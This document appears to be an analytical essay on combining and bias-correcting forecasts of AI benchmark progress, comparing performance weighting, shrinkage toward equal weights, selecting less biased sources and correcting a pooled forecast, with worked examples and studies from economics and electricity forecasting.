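Suppose there are ten test questions. An expert scores 0.55 if five of the correct answers fall in each of the two middle intervals. An expert who underestimates scores 0.06 if three correct answers fall above their 95th percentile, four in the interval just below it and three in the next one down. The score drops to 0.0006 if five fall above the 95th percentile, three in the interval just below it and two in the next one down.

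The model also gives more weight to experts who are more specific. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers the World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease, describes the informativeness score as a measure of how far an expert's distribution departs from a broad reference distribution. According to the paper, even a twofold difference in this score between experts is very noticeable. Calibration scores can differ a thousandfold, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

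The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and scales the products so that the weights add up to 1. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, only experts whose calibration score exceeds a cut-off get any weight, and an optimisation sets the cut-off.

Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviews 33 professional studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to score them, which favours performance weighting. Since the true answers to a study's main questions seldom become known, researchers instead set the weights on some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting then loses part of its advantage.

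*A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"* describes such a check on 62 studies, using every possible split. Its authors had used the classical model themselves and considered the results clearly favourable to it.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, again found that performance weights gave better medians than equal weights, this time in a larger set of 530 experts and 580 test questions. In an earlier draft (2019), they reported that performance weights improved on averaging the experts' medians by 43%, and equal weights by 29%. So about two-thirds of the gain came from combining the experts' whole distributions before taking a median, which needs no track record.

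The model's chi-squared calculation treats the test questions as independent, but AI benchmark results often aren't, which makes it difficult to apply the model to AI forecasts. Also, if every expert underestimates, the model will give most of the weight to the one who does so least, and the pooled forecast will still be too low.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An analyst who knew every source's bias, noise and correlations could always find weights at least as good as equal ones. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and weights can be extremely sensitive to the estimates. For two unbiased sources, the best weight on the first is

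w₁ = (1 − ρr) / (1 + r² − 2ρr),

where r is the first source's standard deviation divided by the second's. With a correlation of 0.8, w₁ is 76% if r is 0.9 but only 27% if r is 1.1. Nobody can distinguish those two values of r with a handful of questions. With a correlation of 0.9 and r at 0.8, the formula gives 140% to the first source and −40% to the second.

Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, cite economic studies by Genre and colleagues (2013) and by Stock and Watson (2004) in which simple averages beat weighted ones for this reason. They devised a test for whether a record is long enough to justify unequal weights. Among the situations in which equal weights would still be better, the analyst finds the one most consistent with the record and calculates how likely it is to produce a record like the one observed. The analyst keeps equal weights unless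 that probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to eight or nine forecasters from the European Central Bank's survey. About 32 past forecasts per person were enough to justify optimal weights for inflation, and about 48 for unemployment. Contribution weights needed fewer. Someone forecasting an unstable future would probably need more than these numbers suggest, because the study left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 and chose the forecasts for training and testing at random, so the weights could draw on later data. The AI records are all much shorter. Steinhardt's 2023 ranking used two benchmarks, the tournament had four AI questions, and AI Digest's survey had five benchmarks.

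If each of the invented sources has a record of only five questions, the standard error of its estimated bias is 15/√5, or 6.7 points. Suppose the analyst estimates the biases of W, X and Y exactly right, but a lucky run makes Z's bias appear to be −2 instead of −8. To cancel the pool's apparent bias, the analyst puts 75% of the weight on Z, 25% on Y and none on W or X. The pool's true bias is then −4.5, an overestimate nearly as large as the underestimate the analyst was trying to remove. The pool is also noisier, and its typical error is 13.6 points, compared with 11.7 for equal weights.

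If the estimate of Z's bias had been off by the same amount in the other direction, at −14, it would have done no harm, and the typical error would have been 10.9. But averaged over all the five-question records that these sources could produce, weights chosen to cancel the bias give a typical error of about 12.8 (allowing negative weights where the estimates imply them). They outperform equal weights only after about 15 independent questions.

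### Shrinking towards equal weights

An analyst with a short record doesn't have to choose between trusting it and ignoring it. The weights can lie part of the way between:

wᵢ = (1 − s)/n + s × ŵᵢ,

where ŵᵢ is the weight that the record suggests and s runs from 0, for equal weights, to 1, for full trust in the record.

Adjusting the weights only halfway from equal after Z's lucky run gives W and X 12.5% each, Y 25% and Z 50%. The pool's bias is then +0.5 and its typical error 11.0, better than with either equal weights or the full adjustment. Halfway weights happen to suit that record, but they also do better averaged over all possible five-question records, with a typical error of about 11.4, compared with 11.7 and 12.8 for the other two methods.

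Shrinkage works because moving partway from equal weights to the weights that would cancel the bias brings most of the gain. Moving halfway removes half the bias, and therefore three-quarters of the squared bias, but adds only a quarter of the extra noise that the full move would add. The right value of s depends on how many independent outcomes the record contains, which for AI benchmarks is usually fewer than the number of questions.

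Dropping a source is more drastic than reducing its weight. If the analyst wrongly drops Z from the invented pool because of a bad run, the bias rises from +5.5 to +10. If only one source in a pool is on the high side, the analyst should keep it unless its record is very poor.

### AI systems as another source

AI systems have recently become plausible members of such a pool. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that they had likely reached parity with superforecasters, based on results from ForecastBench. Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions built automatically from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and the other half comes from questions on Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information,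 collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

The institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would quite often produce gaps at least as large as those observed. The results are compatible with parity but don't establish it, because the test could have missed a real difference.

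Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer, raised several objections that spring. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that in April superforecasters still led on questions from forecasting sites, scoring 80.3 out of 100 against 75.8 for the best AI system. By July, Cassi's system had overtaken them on those questions.

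The objection to the comparison itself has held up better. Superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 exercise understated superforecasters' ability, because they had many questions, little time and no teams.

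Copying matters more to someone building a pool. When the organisers included market prices in the prompt, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If two equally noisy sources have errors this strongly correlated, averaging them reduces the variance by 0.3%. Adding such a system to a pool that already includes the market price would in effect count the price twice. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up prices, though it gives no evidence for any particular one.

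ForecastBench also has no separate score for questions about AI capabilities, only scores for data questions, market questions and the two combined. Superforecasters matched experts overall in the 2022 tournament but underestimated AI progress more, so matching superforecasters overall is weak evidence that a system forecasts AI well. AI systems may share the superforecasters' bias, since language models learn from text that people wrote before the latest progress, and many of the systems' strengths lie in finding base rates.

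An analyst could compare the bias of AI systems and human forecasters by giving several systems the same benchmark questions as a human panel, before the results are known, and recording the signed errors. Testing the systems on old questions would be quicker, but a model may have read the answers during training. Asking for thousands of forecasts would barely shorten the wait, because the record grows only as new models produce independent outcomes. Until that record is longer, an AI system should get at most the same weight as the other sources, and less if it draws on market prices or platform forecasts that the pool already contains.

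## Comparing selection with the correction of a single pool

A correction can remove a bias that every source shares, which positive weights can't do, but only if the past error repeats. The choice between selection and correction therefore depends on how precisely an analyst can estimate the past bias and how much the bias has changed since.

### The error that remains after a correction

Suppose a pool's signed error on each question is a bias B plus noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. An analyst averages the pool's errors on n past questions and adds that average to the next forecast. By then the bias has changed by d, so it is B + d. The corrected forecast's error is

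d + (noise on the new question) − (average noise on the n past questions).

B has cancelled out. If the noise is independent from one question to the next, the expected squared error is

s²(1 + 1/n) + d².

No correction can remove the s² term. The s²/n term arises because the analyst mistakes some past luck for bias, and it shrinks as the record grows. The d² term comes from a change in bias. More questions don't reduce it, and may increase it if the analyst gets them by going further back in time.

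Without a correction, the pool's expected squared error is s² + (B + d)². Setting the two expressions against each other and solving for d shows that correcting a pool with a positive bias helps if

d > s²/(2nB) − B/2.

With a very long record the first term vanishes, so correction helps unless the bias has fallen by more than half.

Now suppose the analyst could instead switch to a source with a smaller positive bias b and the same amount of noise. If its bias also changes by d, its expected squared error is s² + (b + d)². The algebra is the same as before, and correcting the pool beats switching if

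d > s²/(2nb) − b/2.

### A worked example

This example assumes noise of 0.7 logits, a record of four questions, a bias of 0.8 for the pool and a bias of 0.3 for the selected source. The noise and the smaller bias are close to those of AI Digest's respondents in 2025, whose four errors have a standard deviation of 0.68 and an average of 0.27. The pool's bias is invented. The table gives expected squared errors in three cases. Within each case, every source's bias changes by the same amount.

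| Remedy | No change in bias | Bias falls by 0.8 | Bias rises by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pool alone | 1.13 | 0.49 | 1.93 |
| Correct the pool | 0.61 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Select the less biased source | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

If the bias doesn't change, the two remedies are almost equally good, and both are far better than doing nothing. If forecasters notice their mistakes and raise their forecasts, the bias might fall by 0.8 logits. The pool would then be unbiased, so the correction would make it 0.8 too high, while the selected source would be only 0.5 too high. If progress is again faster than forecasters expected and the bias rises by 0.4, the correction still removes the original 0.8, so the corrected pool is 0.4 too low, while the selected source is 0.7 too low.

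With four past questions, correction is the better choice only if the analyst expects the bias to grow by more than about 0.05. With six or more independent questions, correction would also be better when the bias stays the same, because s²/n would be smaller than b². Correlated outcomes favor selection. If the four past errors have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the corrected pool's error in the first column rises from 0.61 to 0.80.

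Most people don't know how the bias will change, but that ignorance alone doesn't favour either remedy. If d has an average of m and a variance of τ², both expected squared errors increase by τ², which cancels when we compare them. Only m matters, that is, whether the analyst expects forecasters to catch up or to fall further behind. (This no longer holds if one source's bias is steadier than the other's, in which case the steadier source has an advantage.)

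The table understates the error of selection because it assumes that the analyst already knows which source is less biased, whereas its figure for correction includes the error from estimating the bias from four questions. An analyst who doesn't know could use the same four questions to choose the source with the average error closer to zero. If the two sources' errors are independent, this analyst picks the wrong one about one time in six, and the expected squared error of selection with no change in bias rises from 0.58 to 0.67. Correction, at 0.61, is then slightly better.

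### Using the errors of 2022 to correct the forecasts of 2025

Hypermind's forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, so the forecast was 1.94 logits too low. An analyst who took that error as the measure of how far people underestimate AI would have added 1.94 logits to the median forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey. The next table uses results reported by Epoch AI to compare that correction with a milder one of 0.58 logits, the average of Hypermind's errors on its four 2022 benchmarks.

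| Benchmark | Median forecast | After adding 1.94 logits | After adding 0.58 logits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 91.9% | 74.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 91.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 82.3% | 54.4% | 40.7% |
| Average miss (points) | 10.1 | 21.8 | 8.4 | – |

The MATH correction more than doubles the average miss. The four-question correction reduces it slightly, but on the logit scale the average squared error rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45, so I don't think this correction clearly helps or hurts.

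This test is unfair to correction. The 1.94 comes from a different pool of forecasters and from a single question whose answer depended on the exact day of the deadline. Any sensible analyst would also shrink a single error before using it as a correction.

MATH was also a new benchmark that few people had tried to beat. In the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, a commenter suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their introduction, and gave the example of Lambada, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% (2.5 logits) within a year. A forecasting error on a new benchmark may be informative about other new benchmarks but much less so about one like SWE-bench Verified, on which companies had been competing for some time.

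The FrontierMath forecasts show how quickly the right correction can change. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast was roughly 11%. Adding 1.94 logits raises it to 46%, within about six points of the result. After the announcement, the median was roughly 51%, and the same addition raises it to 88%, 47 points too high, because the announcement had already produced most of the correction.

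A fairer test is to correct Hypermind's 2023 forecasts by the average of its own 2022 errors. This correction adds 0.58 logits, which raises the MATH forecast to 76.2% and the MMLU forecast to 82.5%, and reduces the average miss from 9.7 points to 5.2. Correcting by the 2022 MATH error alone would have increased the average miss to 15.7 points.

Switching to Metaculus would have given an average miss of about 4.2 points, slightly better than the four-question correction. But Metaculus ranked above Hypermind partly because of these same two results, so selection benefits from hindsight in this comparison, while the correction used only errors known in July 2022. A one-point difference on two benchmarks isn't enough to favour either remedy.

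### Shrinking the correction

An analyst who doubts that the past error will repeat can apply only a fraction k of it. The expected squared error is then

s² + k²s²/n + ((1 − k)B + d)².

As with halfway weights, a half correction (k = 0.5) adds only a quarter as much estimation noise as a full correction. It leaves half the bias in place if the bias hasn't changed, but overshoots by less than a full correction if forecasters have since corrected the bias themselves.

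How much to shrink depends on how large biases usually are. If the biases of comparable sources typically lie about v from zero, and the analyst expects no particular change, the best fraction is

k = v² / (v² + s²/n).

With v at 0.5 and s at 0.7, an analyst should apply 34% of an error measured on one question and 67% of an average over four. The correction based on the MATH error would then be 0.66 logits instead of 1.94, and the average miss on the 2025 benchmarks would have been 9.0 points, slightly better than the 10.1 without any correction. The v of 0.5 is a guess, but shrinking makes a very harmful correction harmless without using any information from 2025.

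### Selecting first and correcting the rest

The analyst can also combine the two remedies by switching to the less biased source and then correcting its remaining bias. The table continues the worked example, assuming the analyst knows in advance which source is less biased.

| Remedy | No change in bias | Bias falls by 0.8 | Bias rises by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the pool by half | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.16 |
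| Select, then correct fully | 0.61 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Select, then correct by half | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The second row is identical to the row for the fully corrected pool. A full correction cancels whatever bias a source had, so selecting a less biased source first gains nothing. Someone who plans to correct fully should look for the source with the least noise and the steadiest bias, even if that bias is large. A source with a bias of 1.2 but noise of 0.5 would have an expected squared error of 0.31 after correction, about half that of either source in the example.

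Selecting before applying a half correction does help, and the combination gives the lowest error of any remedy when the bias stays the same. It does worse than selection alone when forecasters have caught up and better when they have fallen behind. If the three cases are equally likely, the expected error is 0.77 for both the combination and selection alone, compared with 0.84 for the half-corrected pool and 0.88 for the fully corrected one.

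When an analyst weights several sources instead of selecting one, the order of weighting and bias correction can matter. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the procedure that Bates and Granger proposed in 1969, in the paper that began research on combining forecasts. They first corrected each forecast for its average bias, then gave more weight to the one with smaller squared errors over up to six recent periods. Weighting first would penalise a source for a steady bias that the correction would then remove.

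If the weights are equal, the corrections are full, and every source answered the same past questions, correcting each source before averaging gives the same result as correcting the average. This is because the average of the corrected forecasts equals the average forecast adjusted by the average error. But correcting each source separately requires estimating many biases instead of one, which adds noise when the weights or the amount of shrinkage depend on those estimates.

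### What happened when researchers tried both

The nearest direct comparisons come from economics, business and electricity, where forecasters face the same questions again and again.

Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, used cash-flow forecasts that staff had made in the subsidiaries of one company. He corrected them by regression,

corrected forecast = β₀ + β₁ × original forecast,

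where an unbiased forecast would have β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1. As the alternative, he combined forecasts from staff and from two statistical models in various ways. The table shows the median change in squared error, compared with the staff's original forecasts, for the best version of each remedy.

| Type of series | Best correction | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary (varying around a fixed level) | −24% | −22% |
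| With a trend | −8% | −16% |
| Seasonal | +3% | −16% |
| With a trend and seasonal | −20% | −30% |

Correction did better only on series that stayed around the same level, and only by a small margin. AI benchmark scores have a strong trend, so they resemble the series on which combination did better. Blanc also tried 16 kinds of combination and four kinds of correction, which gave combination more chances to produce a good result. The staff's main fault was reading patterns into noise, which averaging with a model reduces. Averaging wouldn't remove an underestimate that the staff and the model shared.

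For series with a trend, Blanc's correction worked best when he applied it to the predicted change instead of the predicted level. For AI, this would mean comparing the improvement forecasters expected with the improvement that occurred, which would also reduce some of the problems caused by outdated starting figures.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) compares correction with weighting on forecasts by European grid operators. In Italy, a fixed correction reduced the squared error by 82%, more than weighting did. In Hungary and Denmark, the same kind of correction increased it by 33% and 66%, while weighting reduced it by 47% and 11%. The correction relied on a ratio between early and final versions of the data. It reduced the error where that ratio was large and steady, and increased it where the ratio was small or drifted.

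*Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997) warns that regression corrections like Blanc's can make forecasts worse "by correcting for biases that no longer apply", and suggests giving recent errors more weight. Doing so reduces d, but it also reduces the effective number of past questions and so increases s²/n. It is also hard to tell when a bias has changed. Blanc tried to detect such changes and allow for them, but his corrections became significantly less accurate for every type of series.

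Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, tested a simple correction on the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional economists. They took the average forecast and added half of its most recent error. With the pandemic years excluded, this reduced the typical error of forecasts one quarter ahead by 14% for unemployment and 15% for economic growth, but made no difference for inflation.

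The benefit almost disappeared four quarters ahead, where correcting by even the best fraction of the last error improved the unemployment forecasts by only 2% and the growth forecasts by 1%. The one-quarter figures also depend on economists knowing how wrong their last forecast was before the official data come out. When the correction used the latest error they could have known, the gain was 1% for unemployment and roughly nothing for the rest. Someone forecasting AI a year ahead has the same problem, since the newest error available comes from a forecast made at least a year ago.

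This result is less discouraging for AI forecasts than it looks. Economists' errors tend to run in one direction for a few quarters and then reverse, and Liu and Vasnev's correction relies on those runs. A persistent tendency to underestimate AI would last longer, so old errors would still be evidence of it. We don't know whether AI forecasters have such a tendency or just had a bad run in 2022.

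The pandemic affected the economists' record much as MATH affects Hypermind's. With the pandemic years included, adding half of the last error made the unemployment forecasts 16% worse over the whole period, because after an extreme quarter the correction moved the next forecast far in a direction that no longer made sense.

Liu and Vasnev also simulated 120 periods in which the errors of two forecasts were strongly persistent for the first half and weakly persistent afterwards. In the second half, adding half of the last error increased the squared error by 11%. Estimating the best fraction from the whole history increased it by 21%, because the estimate still reflected the old pattern. When persistence rose instead, the two methods reduced the squared error by 45% and 38%, respectively. The worked example shows a similar pattern, although in it the bias itself changes rather than its persistence.

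In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an AI agent searched for good ways to combine forecasts. One of its methods ranked forecasters with more weight on recent results, then corrected the combined forecast for its recent bias. On data that had not been used to design the method, its typical error was 19% lower than that of a simple average. Without the correction, it was only 1–2% lower. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the correction rather than from choosing forecasters, though this was one dataset and one of several methods the agent produced.

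### A test that would decide between them

None of these studies concerns AI capabilities, and the comparisons above that cover AI capabilities were put together after the results were known. A proper test would begin with a fixed list of sources, such as the expert and superforecaster medians from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Metaculus median, AI Digest's median and a trend with a stated window. The organisers would choose questions with fixed deadlines before seeing any forecasts, and every source would forecast all of them on the same date.

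The organisers would also publish the competing rules in advance, in enough detail for a stranger to apply them:

- leave the expert median alone
- add its average past error, in logits, to each forecast
- add that error after shrinking it by a stated formula
- switch to the source whose average past error is closest to zero
- switch to that source and then apply the shrunken correction
- average all the sources equally

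Each rule must use the same past questions, or the one with the longer record will have an unfair advantage. No rule may use an error that forecasters couldn't have known when they made the new forecast. The organisers also have to decide beforehand how to treat a score of 100%, which has no finite logit. They must also decide which kinds of question share a correction. For example, correcting AI Digest's forecast of public concern about AI by its error on revenue would have nearly doubled a forecast that was already about three times too high.

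Yes/no questions, which include most questions about dangerous-capability thresholds, need a different correction. An analyst can add a constant to the logit of every past probability, choosing the constant that gives the best log score. The average corrected probability then equals the share of events that happened. If every event in the record happened, as with the tournament's four AI results, no finite constant is large enough, and the method would push every probability toward 1. The record must therefore include some events that didn't happen.

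The comparison should be judged only on later questions, because a step that improves the fit to past data can make forecasts worse on new data. Another method from the AI agent's search included a step that improved its fit to the search data. On held-out data, the method was 9% worse than a simple average with that step and about level with the average without it. Besides squared error, the organisers should report each rule's average signed error, because a planner loses more when a capability arrives two years earlier than forecast than when it arrives two years later. They should also report how much each source's bias changed between the old and new questions, because correction might win only because progress happened to speed up that year.

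The number of questions needed to tell which method is better depends on how the bias changes. In the worked example, suppose the noise in the two sources has a correlation of 0.8 and the analyst re-estimates the correction for each question from fresh data. If the bias falls by 0.8, about 20 independent questions would make selection's lead twice its standard error. If the bias rises by 0.4, correction's lead is smaller, and reaching the same threshold would take about 100 questions. If the bias doesn't change, the test might never find a winner, but the choice of method would hardly matter.

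AI benchmarks don't produce 100 independent outcomes in a year, so the test would have to run for several years and group results that depend on the same model. A small first round is already possible. AI Digest's four errors from 2025 average +0.27 logits, and the shrinkage formula above would shrink that to +0.18, enough to raise a forecast of 50% to 54.5%. Anyone could commit to adding 0.18 logits to the medians of the 2026 survey that Epoch AI invited its readers to take, then compare the result with the uncorrected medians and with other sources' forecasts from the same month.
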